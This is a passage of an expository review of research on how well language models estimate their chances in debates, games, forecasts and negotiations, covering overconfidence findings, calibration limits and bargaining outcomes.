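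*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* found that its judges made a similar mistake with the first reasoning models. It repeated its test for early 2025, using models from late 2024 as the reference. The judges estimated mathematical ability fairly accurately for three new models that did not reason at length, but their estimates were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low for five that did. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the squared error, but the difference was not statistically significant.

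The judge may not have caused this error. The researchers used older models to convert its comparisons into scores, and that conversion may have stopped working when models began to solve problems in a new way. Either way, experience with one generation of models was a poor guide to the next. But the method did not fail with every new generation, and its error did not grow as new models surpassed the best reference model by larger margins.

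Kim's results do not show whether models' beliefs about rivals are outdated, because the prompts left out the opponents' names and release dates. Newer models guessed lower against other AIs, with medians of 0 for GPT-5 and 15 for GPT-4 Turbo. They may have learned from their training text that AI systems had improved, or they may have been better at working through the game. Researchers could test this more clearly by asking models to forecast the scores of named rivals released before and after the models' training text ends, then comparing the errors.

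### Whether models revise their estimates during play

A poor first estimate matters less if a model corrects it as the contest goes on. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that a model keeps the same depth of reasoning throughout a repeated game because it does not revise its belief about the other players. One prediction is that, in games where players contribute to a shared fund, models will not contribute less as the rounds go on, although people tend to.

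Other research suggests that models can adapt to their opponents. In a repeated guessing game, Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi, in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that larger models were better at predicting their opponents' moves. The models saw the history of earlier rounds, and one version of the prompt also told them to consider how the other players would adjust. Models that can revise their estimates when given that instruction may not do so without it.

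In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, the models' guesses moved towards 0 over repeated rounds, much as people's do. This is weak evidence that the models revised their view of their opponents, because guesses can fall even if no player changes its estimate of how well the others reason. For example, if every player guesses two-thirds of the previous round's average and the first average is 50, the guesses in the next three rounds are about 33, 22 and 15.

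Feedback about particular models is more informative. The forecasters in Todasco's prediction market became more accurate over the rounds, but they learned which answers had been correct. In a debate or negotiation, a model sees only its opponent's arguments or offers and has to judge for itself how good they are.

### Underrated, overrated or ignored

The evidence does not show that models generally underrate their opponents. In the guessing game, models expected too much reasoning from other AIs, while they overestimated people in some cases and underestimated them in others. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the models that judged each other's code probably overrated it too. The clearest underestimates were of the first reasoning models, and those came from a method calibrated on older models.

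Descriptions of their opponents changed models' guesses, sometimes by a lot. It is less clear that models use these descriptions when they estimate their chances of winning. A model might guess a lower number against a skilled opponent but give the same probability of winning a debate whether or not it is told that its opponent is highly skilled.

A model with a high opinion of its rivals can still overplace itself, since it may overrate itself by even more. The guessing game cannot detect this because a player's guess reflects what it expects from the others and does not include a separate estimate of its own ability.

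## What models say about their chances of winning a contest

To estimate its chance of winning, a player has to compare its own ability with its opponent's. The main test of this in language models is Prasad and Nguyen's debate experiment, in which two copies of o3-mini each predicted that they would beat the other. Between February and May 2025, the researchers tested ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

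### The debates

Each debate was about one of six policy motions, such as whether the G20 countries should join a single carbon market. The two sides wrote their opening speeches at the same time, then their rebuttals, then their closing speeches. After each speech, a model rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 and explained its reasoning. In most conditions, its opponent could not see the rating or the explanation.

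Each of the four main conditions had 60 debates. In one, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and knew that the copy was equally competent. In one of these three, the models were also told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another, the debaters saw each other's estimates. The table gives the models' average estimate of their chance of winning after each speech, and the share of debates that ended with both sides estimating above 75%.

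| Condition | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told the odds are 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, estimates public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Making the estimates public had almost no effect. It is unclear whether those debaters were told that their odds were 50%. According to the paper's main text, the prompt left this figure out, but the prompt printed in the appendix includes it. The results suggest that the main text is right, since they closely match those of the ordinary debates against copies.

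Human debaters are also overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study by Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. The students' estimates had a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the models' opening estimates against different models. Prasad and Nguyen take the wider spread as a sign that people adjust their estimates more to the situation. That may be true, but estimates can also vary widely without following the real odds.

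### Why the average should be 50%

Every debate has one winner and one loser, so debaters win half the time on average. If their estimates of their own chances of winning are calibrated, those estimates should average close to 50%. This holds even if some debaters are much better than others. For example, if the side opposing the motion has a 70% chance of winning, calibrated debaters who know this will say 70% and 30%, which average 50%.

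By this measure, models debating different models were overconfident by 23 points after their opening speeches and 33 points after their closing ones. Models debating copies of themselves were overconfident by 14 and 25 points. These gaps are much too large to be due to chance, and calculating them doesn't require knowing who won the debates.

Debates between copies of the same model show which models were overconfident better than debates between different models do. Each model's estimates should average 50% against its copies, whereas a strong model may be right to give itself a 70% chance against weaker ones. Against copies, nine of the ten models began significantly above 50%. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which averaged 43% after its opening speeches and 49% at the end. DeepSeek Chat (54.6%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56.3%) were only slightly overconfident at the start, while a small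 distilled version of DeepSeek R1 gave itself 76.7%. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that reasoning models or larger models were less overconfident.

A debater can have good reason to become more confident as a debate goes on, but its opponent should then become less confident, so the average confidence of the two sides should not rise. It rose by about 10 points in debates between different models and 11 points in debates between copies of the same model. This made the estimates less accurate, even though the debaters had more information.

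Telling the models that their odds were exactly 50% brought the average opening estimate to 50.0%, but not every model was calibrated. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave itself 36% and Qwen-Max 43%, which offset higher estimates from GPT-4o mini (57%) and others. Gemini and Qwen-Max then raised their estimates to 54% and 62%, which accounted for about half of the rise in the average to 57.1%. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote exactly 50 after every opening and closing speech. A model that repeats a figure from its prompt is following instructions, so this condition is weak evidence of how well models assess themselves.

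### Whether both sides can be 75% sure

Prasad and Nguyen call it a logical impossibility for both sides of a debate to put their chances of winning above 75%. This is true of calibrated debaters with the same information, because their estimates must add up to 100%, but calibrated debaters with different information can both be that confident in some debates.

Suppose that in a third of debates both sides have a strong case, and either is equally likely to win. In another third only the proposing side has a strong case, and in the rest only the opposing side does. When only one side has a strong case, that side always wins. Each side knows how strong its own case is but not its opponent's. A side with a strong case has a 50% chance of winning in half of its debates and is certain to win the other half, so it should put its chance at 75%. Both sides will therefore estimate 75% in a third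 of all debates, even though their estimates are perfectly calibrated.

No set of calibrated debaters can do this in more than a third of their debates. Suppose that N debates produce H estimates of 75% or more. If the estimates are calibrated, at least 75% of those debaters win. There are only N winners in total, so:

0.75H ≤ N

At most a quarter of the H confident debaters lose. Each debate in which both sides are confident produces one confident loser, so the number of such debates, D, cannot be larger than the number of confident losers:

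D ≤ 0.25H ≤ N/3

The same argument works for any threshold t and gives a limit of N(1 − t)/t. At 90%, both sides can be confident in at most a ninth of the debates. At 50%, the limit is N, which is all of the debates. Both sides ended above 50% in all 60 debates between different models, but that does not by itself prove that they were miscalibrated.

Both sides ended above 75% in 37 of those 60 debates. Calibrated estimates would allow this in at most 20, so the debaters' estimates were clearly miscalibrated. The detailed results show that another 19 debates had one side above 75%, which makes 93 such estimates in total. Since each debate has only one winner, at most 56 of those 93 debaters, or 60%, could have won, whatever the judges decided.

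The evidence from debates against copies is weaker. Both sides ended above 75% in 21 debates, one more than the limit. Of the 62 debaters who ended above 75%, at most 41 (66%) could have won. This is below 75%, but with so few estimates, the shortfall could be partly due to chance. The average estimate of 75.2% is much better evidence that these models were overconfident.

The limit of one third is also generous to the models, because they had much less private information than the debaters in the example above. By the end of a debate, both sides had read each other's openings and rebuttals, and the main thing each side knew that the other didn't was its own closing speech.

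### What might have inflated the estimates

The models always gave their estimates before seeing the opponent's latest speech. After the opening round, a model had read one well-organised case for its own side and none for the other. A careful debater would consider that its opponent had probably written an equally good one, but a model that judged only what it had read would think it was ahead.

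The models gave their opening estimates before seeing any opposing arguments, so misjudging those arguments cannot explain why the estimates were too high. The models may have underestimated the opponent, overrated their own speeches, or not compared the two. The later rise in their estimates could also come from underrating what the opponent had written. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask each debater to score both sides' speeches.

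The debate format may also have encouraged confidence. The rebuttal template had a section called "Why We Prevail", and in the closing template the debater had to explain why it should win despite any points it had lost. A model therefore estimated its chances just after arguing that it deserved to win. The debater also had to identify weak points in the rebuttal template, but mainly so that it could defend them.

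Some of the estimates may not have matched how likely the models thought they were to win. The models were prompted to think of the estimates as bets, and the appendix describes rules under which the winner collected tokens from the loser. One model wrote that a debate was very close but that it would bet more than 50 to show how confident it was. Another reasoned that its copy would bet a high amount, so it should bet the maximum. The tokens had no value outside the experiment, but such reasoning can still affect the numbers.

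To find out how often this happened, Prasad and Nguyen had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each estimate with the model's private reasoning. Gemini classified estimates as higher than the reasoning supported 11.6% of the time in debates against copies and 3.1% of the time in debates between different models. Most of the discrepancies were small. Strategic betting therefore probably explains only a small part of the overconfidence, although Gemini had to interpret explanations that were often vague.

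A test with a fourth round suggests that the models' opening estimates are not very stable. Only five models could follow the longer format reliably. Their estimates averaged 49.7% at the start and 58.6% by the end, a rise similar to that in the main experiment. Prasad and Nguyen attribute the low start to the choice of models, but the same five had opening estimates averaging 59% in the three-round debates against copies and 73% in those against different models, so something else must have lowered their estimates.

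### Unreliable judges

Prasad and Nguyen also used a panel of six AI judges (two copies each of QwQ-32B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek Chat) to try to determine who had won the debates between different models. All six agreed in only 23 of the 60 debates. The judges gave the win to the side opposing the motion 71.7% of the time, although the researchers had written the motions to be balanced.

The opposing side may have had a real advantage, perhaps because criticising a detailed proposal is easier than defending one. In that case, an opposing debater that gave itself a 70% chance of winning was about right, while a proposing debater with the same estimate was overconfident by about 40 points. Alternatively, the judges may have been biased towards the opposing side. No human experts judged the debates, so it is unclear which explanation is correct.

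Without reliable verdicts, the experiment can show that the estimates were too high on average, but not whether models won more often when their estimates were higher. For example, it can't show whether a model that estimates its chances at 90% wins more often than one that estimates 70%.

### Neglecting the opponent

In another variant, the models again debated copies of themselves, but the prompt told them that their opponent was a highly skilled debater. Their opening estimates of their chance of winning averaged 63.9%, almost the same as the 64.1% average when models were told they were facing an equal. The average then rose to 70.6%, a smaller increase than the usual 11 points.

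One explanation is that the models based their opening estimates on their own speeches and paid little attention to who the opponent was. People do something similar. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had participants decide whether to enter a market in which only the highest-ranked entrants made money. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill than when it depended on chance. This difference was largest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have overlooked that the other volunteers had also signed up because they thought they were good. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect.

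The debates are only weak evidence that models make the same mistake. A model that considers itself highly skilled would learn little from hearing that its opponent is highly skilled too, so the similarity between its estimates in the two conditions could be reasonable. A clearer test would be to describe some opponents as beginners and others as champions.

The models also differed in how their estimates changed. When the opponent was described as skilled, the opening estimate fell from 69% to 55% for Gemma 3 27B and from 70% to 63% for o3-mini, but rose from 55% to 63% for DeepSeek Chat and from 71% to 75% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. With only 12 estimates per model in each condition, some of these changes are probably noise, but a few models may have taken the description into account.

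Information about the opponent had some effect on the models' opening estimates, which were 9 points lower when they were told that they were facing an equally competent copy than when they were facing a different model. However, this message may have lowered the estimates mainly by making it explicit that the contest was even.

Neglecting the opponent can also cause underconfidence. People who face a very hard task, such as the quiz on Amazonian plants, often expect to lose. If models neglect their opponents in the same way, they should underestimate their chances in contests they find difficult. The debates could not test this, since all the motions called for the kind of persuasive writing that models produce easily.

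A simpler possibility is that models tend to write a number around 70 when asked how likely a favourable outcome is. Prasad and Nguyen note that people often use "probably" and "likely" to mean about 70%, close to the models' average opening estimate of 73%. A default number would explain why describing the opponent made so little difference, but not why the estimates rose to 83%.

### Asking models to consider losing

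Prasad and Nguyen tested two prompts intended to reduce overconfidence. One told the models to think through why they would win and why their opponent could win. With this prompt, the models' confidence in debates against copies of themselves rose by about 3 points, from 67.0% after the opening speech to 70.1% at the end, compared with 11 points without it.

The final estimates improved less than this suggests. The prompt did not lower the opening estimates, which were 3 points higher than in the ordinary debates against copies, and the final average was only 5 points lower than in those debates. The models were still overconfident by 20 points. Considering reasons for losing seems to have prevented most of the increase in confidence without correcting the initial error.

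The other prompt asked the models to reason from different perspectives. It limited the rise to 5.7 points, but the average started at 71.0% and ended at 76.7%, slightly higher than without the prompt. A smaller rise is a poor measure of success if the starting point is higher.

Telling the models that the odds were even was much more effective, but it works only when someone already knows the odds. In most contests, people ask a model for an estimate because nobody knows them.

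### Forecasts in poker, chess and other games

Games have an advantage over debates because the rules determine the winner. They would also allow the same test of average confidence. In a game with seven players and one winner, the players' estimates of their own chances of winning should average one in seven, or 14%. But studies of models playing games generally measure how well the models play or understand the current position, and rarely collect their estimates of their chances of winning the whole contest.

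*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) measures how accurately models judge their chances of winning a poker hand. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played 50 tournaments of 20 hands each. The researchers searched the models' reasoning for claims about their chances and compared these with chances calculated by simulating the remaining cards. The score uses only the size of the error, so a model that overestimates its chances by 10 points gets the same score as one that underestimates them by 10. Reporting the direction as well would show whether the models overrate their hands.

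Asking for forecasts before each tournament would be just as useful. Claude Opus 4.6 finished first in 14 of the 50 tournaments, so a calibrated estimate of its own chances would have been about 28%, twice the average for the table. A model that rates itself above its rivals can be right, and its record of wins makes it possible to check.

To estimate its chances of winning a hand, a poker player also needs to judge what cards its opponent holds. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) asked three small open models for such judgments in two simple forms of poker and three other games with hidden information. They compared the models' stated probabilities with those that would be correct if the opponent played a nearly optimal strategy. On average, a model would have had to move 25 to 29% of its probability from some possibilities to others to match the correct probabilities.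 Errors this large would distort a model's estimate of its chances of winning, but they could make it too low as easily as too high.

Chess studies have similar limitations. *LLM CHESS* (2025) reports a "win percentage" for each position, but calculates it with a formula used by the chess website Lichess instead of asking the models to estimate it. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) examines models' confidence in a version of chess with hidden pieces, but this again concerns their beliefs about the position. In the negotiation game Diplomacy, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) measures how often models break promises and how they rate their relationships with other players.

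Some researchers infer a model's confidence from its actions. In *Age of LLM* (2026), models including GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro fought one-on-one wars in which they could offer peace. Only one of 14 peace proposals succeeded, and the study suggests that a model refuses peace when it believes it can still win.

These refusals are not evidence of overconfidence, because a win is worth three points and peace is worth one. If a defeat is worth nothing, fighting on earns more points on average than peace whenever a model's chance of winning is above one third. Two equally matched models that each correctly put their chances at 50% would therefore both refuse. The only model that accepted peace, GLM 5.2, was losing at the time.

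Evidence about newer models' confidence in their own work comes mostly from tasks without an opponent. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 5.5, predict how much various ideas, some of them their own, would improve a machine-learning system. After allowing for each model's general optimism, it found that the models rated their own ideas at most 0.03 standard deviations too favourably, which is close to zero. This result does not show how the same models would rate their chances against a competitor.

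### Forecasting other people's contests

Models can be well calibrated about contests they do not take part in. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 men's football World Cup before they were played. For each match, the models gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw after 90 minutes.

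The researchers scored these forecasts with a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes:

score = sum over outcomes of (stated probability − result)²

The score is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome's forecast probability and its result, which is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives the first team a 60% chance, a draw 25% and the second team 15%. If the first team wins, the score is 0.4² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.245. If the match is a draw, the score is 0.6² + 0.75² + 0.15² = 0.945. Giving every outcome a one-third chance always scores 0.667.

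A day before the matches, the models' average scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546 (lower is better), and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Web search improved the average from 0.535 to 0.512. Two hours before the matches, Gemini with web search scored 0.497, nearly the same as the 0.498 for bookmakers' closing odds.

Schröder and colleagues found no consistent bias in the probabilities, although forecasts in some ranges were too high or too low. They averaged the seven models' forecasts first, so one model's overconfidence could have offset another's underconfidence. But the models' forecasts were very similar (their average correlation was 0.94), which leaves limited room for such differences. The models also gave a separate confidence score for each forecast. When this score was relatively high, the outcome they considered most likely happened 73% of the time,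 compared with 50% when the score was relatively low.

The two studies do not show that taking part in a contest makes models worse at judging it, because they differ in many other ways. The models in the football study were newer, and some of their forecasts drew on news and betting odds. There is also far more information about national football teams than about how two language models will perform in a debate.

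The format of the answers may matter even more. Models forecasting football had to give probabilities for all three outcomes that added up to 100%, so they could not make both teams favourites. Each debater gave only its own chance of winning, without having to state the opponent's chance or make the two add up to 100%.

Models can also be overconfident when judging work they did not do. In the programming experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, separate copies that had not done the work greatly overestimated its chance of success. To compare participants and outsiders fairly, researchers could show the same speeches to a debater and to a copy that is only watching, and ask each for both sides' chances of winning. If the debater rated its own side's chances higher than the spectator did, taking part would be a likely cause of the difference.

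## What models expect from a negotiation and what they get

A debater that overrates its chances only makes a bad forecast, but in a dispute that could be settled, a side that overrates its chances may turn down an offer that would have left it better off.

A negotiator's reservation price is the worst price it would still accept. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a house sale in which the buyer can pay at most $235,000 and the seller can accept no less than $225,000. Any price in between leaves both sides better off than no sale, and economists call this range the zone of possible agreement. The two sides have $10,000 to divide, so at a price of $228,000 the buyer gains $7,000 and the seller $3,000. If the seller's limit were above the buyer's, no price would suit both, and they should walk away.

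Negotiators usually don't know each other's limits, so they can miss a deal even when the range of prices both would accept is wide. A buyer who believes the seller would accept $215,000 may hold out for $220,000 and end up without a deal.

### When two optimists can settle

In the house sale, the prompt states each side's limit. In a dispute, each side has to work out its own limit from its chance of winning. Suppose A and B both claim a prize worth 1, and if they do not settle, they fight a contest that one of them wins. A puts its chance of winning at p_A, and contesting would cost it c_A. It therefore expects p_A − c_A from the contest and should reject any smaller share of the prize. B should reject anything below p_B − c_B. A deal that both prefer exists only if these two minimum shares fit within the prize:

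(p_A − c_A) + (p_B − c_B) ≤ 1

Rearranging gives the settlement condition:

p_A + p_B − 1 ≤ c_A + c_B

The left side is the amount by which the sum of the two believed chances exceeds 100%. The right side is what the two parties save by not contesting.

If both sides put their chances of winning at 0.6 and contesting costs each of them 0.15, the excess is 0.2 and the savings are 0.3, so they can settle. Each needs at least 0.45, so any deal that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 is acceptable to both. If both put their chances at 0.8 and the costs stay the same, the excess is 0.6. Each then needs at least 0.65, or 1.3 in total, so no division of the prize can satisfy both.

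As both sides become more optimistic, the range of possible agreements shrinks and then disappears. With accurate beliefs of 0.5 each, A's share could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. If both beliefs rise to 0.6, the range is a third as wide, and above 0.65 no agreement is possible.

The condition depends only on the sum of the two beliefs, so one overconfident side does not always prevent a deal. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.4, they can settle with A getting a share between 0.65 and 0.75. If each side's true chance is 0.5, A's overconfidence has gotten it a larger share at the expense of B, which was underconfident.

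These calculations assume that both sides care only about their expected gain and that bargaining does not change their beliefs. They show only whether an acceptable deal exists, not whether the two sides will find it. They still give a sense of how much overconfidence matters. In the previous section, copies of one model that debated each other ended with an average estimate of 75% for their own chance of winning. With these beliefs, two disputants could settle only if their combined cost of contesting was at least half the value of the prize.

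### How people disagree about the same lawsuit

Economists have tested this kind of optimism in people. In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1993), pairs of students played an injured motorcyclist suing for $100,000 and the driver who had hit him. Both students read the same case file, and before bargaining, each privately predicted how much a judge would award. The motorcyclists predicted about $14,500 more on average than the drivers. The larger the gap within a pair, the less likely the pair was to settle.

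Similarly, if each side cares only about the money, a settlement is possible when the gap between the two predicted awards is no larger than the combined cost of going to court.

This correlation could have had another cause. For example, stubborn people might both make extreme predictions and refuse to compromise. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews later experiments that changed the gap directly. When participants learned their roles before reading the file, their predictions differed by about $18,600 and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles after reading it, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. People who already know which side they are on apparently read the evidence selectively. In another experiment, asking participants to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the failure rate from 35% to 4%.

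Optimism can also delay a deal without preventing it. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that strikes in simulated wage bargaining lasted longer when the two sides' views of a fair outcome were more biased.

### Beliefs about a counterpart in TERMS-Bench

To study failures like these in models, researchers need to know whether a deal was possible and what each side believed. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test in which models bargain over a price with a computer program. The program has a hidden reservation price, level of urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). These determine its offers and decisions, which GPT-5.2 only puts into words.

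Each of the 13 models negotiated 1,800 times, sometimes as the buyer and sometimes as the seller. In a third of the negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides. The models also reported what they believed about the program's hidden traits. The table shows eight of the models, ordered by the accuracy of these beliefs. Belief error is the average error across the three traits, so lower is better. The last column counts a missed deal as zero.

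| Model | Belief error | Missed deals | Deals where none was feasible | Share of available gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.212 | 0.9% | 0% | 60% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.218 | 4.9% | 0% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.222 | 0.7% | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.228 | 0.8% | 0% | 61% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.237 | 1.8% | 0.17% | 60% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.247 | 0.1% | 0% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.251 | 47.8% | 0% | 19% |
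| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.271 | 0.3% | 0% | 64% |

Apart from GPT-4o-mini, the models rarely missed a feasible deal. They almost never made a deal when none was feasible, and Qwen3.6-Plus's rate of 0.17% is one negotiation out of 600. The program never agrees to a price beyond its limit, so such a deal could happen only if the model went beyond its own limit.

For every frontier model, the error in its beliefs about the program stayed level or grew over ten rounds of bargaining, although each offer gave the model more evidence. This resembles the debates, where estimates got worse as the speeches accumulated. However, most of the error was in beliefs about the program's stance, which matter less for reaching a deal than beliefs about its reservation price. The combined score also ignores the direction of the errors, so it does not show whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic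 about that price.

Models with more accurate beliefs did not get better results either. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but captured less of the available gain than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the least accurate.

To measure how much the errors reduced earnings, Zhang and colleagues gave some models better information and checked how much this narrowed the gap between their earnings and those of a near-optimal strategy. Replacing the models' own beliefs with the best estimate that the evidence allowed closed 18% of the gap for Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only 1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Revealing the program's actual traits closed the whole gap for Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.7. These two models bargained well when they knew the other side's traits for certain, but less well when they had only probabilities.

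GPT-4o-mini missed nearly half of the possible deals. Wrong beliefs, such as too much optimism about getting better terms, cannot explain most of its losses, because telling it the traits of the program it was negotiating with recovered almost none of them. A simple rule that conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer captured twice as much of the available gain as GPT-4o-mini did.

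### Knowing what the other side wants

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty. Each copy gave the terms different weights. In some conditions, one or both also received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

A seller who learns that the buyer cares most about the warranty and hardly at all about delivery should offer the warranty in return for something the seller values. The table shows the results of 100 negotiations in each condition. A result of 0 is as bad for a side as walking away, and 1 is the best possible contract for that side.

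| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error. The seller's loss of 0.044 and the rise in failed negotiations could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the seller benefited from the information.

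Cosentino and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning and found that informed models identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. Informed sellers then moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, but got little in return. When the two sides wanted different options, such as interiors or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price.

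The buyers, by contrast, tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. The same model was therefore accommodating as a seller and firm as a buyer. It may have been imitating the car salesmen and customers in its training text, though the experiment did not test this.

Requiring both sides to name a concession and a demand before each offer did not help. Among informed pairs, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the contracts were no more efficient.

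These results seem to conflict with TERMS-Bench, where two models profited greatly from learning the other side's traits. But the models in TERMS-Bench were newer, bargained over a single number, and learned the program's exact limit. A buyer who knows that a seller will accept $225,000 can aim for that price, while a list of priorities helps only a negotiator who can plan a series of trades.

### Bad deals instead of no deal

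The sellers in the car negotiations behaved differently from the optimists in the lawsuit experiments. An overoptimistic negotiator ends up with no deal because it rejects terms that are better than its real alternative, expecting to do better still. An overly agreeable one gets a deal, but accepts poor terms or gives away most of the available gain to accommodate the other side.

In most experiments, models have erred towards accepting bad deals. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba over supply contracts, and 98.9% ended in agreement. But the least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the most capable.

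A weak model may have accepted a loss-making contract because it miscalculated its profit, so such contracts don't prove agreeableness. The models took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. Among people, such delay can be a sign of optimism, but Liang and Xu interpret the extra rounds here as a search for better terms, because the most capable models took longer than the least capable and reached more efficient contracts.

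A tournament of 15,000 negotiations gives better evidence that pressure from an opponent can produce bad deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five models from 2025 played each other as buyers and sellers. The prompt told them to calculate their gain before accepting an offer. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in an average of 2.3% of negotiations where no price suited both sides, but in 11.5% of those against o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 9.5% of such negotiations with o3. When o3 played a copy of itself and no price suited both sides, neither side accepted a loss.

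Being accommodating did not guarantee more deals. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the fastest concessions of the five models, yet it reached a deal in only 86% of the cases where one was possible and captured only 24% of the available gain in the deals it closed. OpenAI's o3 closed 98% and captured 47%. Bergemann and colleagues attribute Flash's poor results to its accommodating strategy. This is plausible for the bad terms but less convincing for the missed deals, because they measured concession speed only in successful negotiations. Flash may have conceded quickly in some negotiations and walked away too early from others.

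The house sale shows agreeableness most clearly. Shah and colleagues had four small OpenAI models negotiate with copies of themselves, 100 times each. Human pairs settled at a median price of $230,000, the middle of the range. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain, and o4-mini settled at $226,300. Some model sellers revealed their limit early, against their instructions. A seller too optimistic about the buyer would have held out for a higher price.

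These models may have been bad at judging their position rather than agreeable. In a second experiment, the prompt gave one side a stronger alternative to the deal and less time pressure. With o4-mini on both sides, the median price was $226,300 when the seller had this advantage and $235,000 when the buyer had it, the reverse of what one would expect.

Friendly or hostile language can also affect how models bargain. All 13 models in TERMS-Bench captured less of the available gain when the program's messages reflected its stance than when they were neutral. Zhang and colleagues suggest that warm messages led the models to concede too much.

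High agreement rates do not show that models have realistic expectations, because an overly optimistic model may still make a deal. It may begin by expecting an excellent price and then give way as soon as the other side objects.

### Satisfaction afterwards and expectations beforehand

Asking models how they feel about a deal might reveal disappointed expectations. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models bargain as buyers and sellers over items from an online marketplace, then gave them a 16-question survey designed for people. In some negotiations, the researchers prompted the seller to open with a price above its target.

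With GPT-4o on both sides, the high opening price lowered buyers' results from −0.04 to −0.41, on a scale where 1 means paying their target price and 0 means paying a maximum that the researchers had calculated for scoring. The buyers never saw this maximum, so exceeding it did not break their instructions. Yet their average satisfaction with the outcome barely changed, from 4.96 to 5.00 on a seven-point scale. It changed by at most 0.05 points for each of the four models tested this way. In one negotiation over a flat, the buyer paid $2,450 instead of $2,150 but reported more satisfaction with the process.

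Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyers saw talking the seller down from a high price as a success. If so, the opening price had lowered their expectations, and satisfaction depended on the difference between the final price and the price they had come to expect. But a model that tends to answer surveys politely could give the same ratings. To tell which explanation is right, the researchers would have needed to know what price the buyers expected, which neither the survey nor the scores for the final price measured.

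Measuring it would be easy. Before the first offer, a researcher could privately ask each side what price it expects, how likely it thinks a deal is, and where it believes the other side's limit lies. If the two sides then agree on a price, each side's overoptimism is:

buyer's overoptimism = actual price − price the buyer expected

seller's overoptimism = price the seller expected − actual price

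When these are added together, the actual price cancels out:

combined overoptimism = price the seller expected − price the buyer expected

Suppose that in the house sale the buyer expects to pay $227,000, the seller expects to get $233,000, and they settle at $229,000. The buyer was too optimistic by $2,000 and the seller by $4,000, which add up to the $6,000 gap between their predictions. As in the lawsuit experiments, the gap can be measured even if they fail to agree. This matters because a study of completed deals alone would leave out the pairs whose optimism prevented a deal.

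A buyer with a low limit has good reason to expect a low price, so a gap between the buyer's and seller's expected prices in a single negotiation does not prove that either side reasoned badly. But if both sides are well calibrated and are asked what price they would expect if they reached a deal, their answers should be right on average over many completed deals, so the average gap should be close to zero.

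Asking a model for a prediction might affect how it bargains, since a model that has just written "$227,000" may treat that figure as a target. The researcher should leave out the question in half of the negotiations and check whether the results differ. It would also help to repeat, with models, the human experiment in which participants learned their roles only after reading the file. If a model's prediction shifted in its own favour when it learned its role first, the role would be the cause, since the evidence would be identical.

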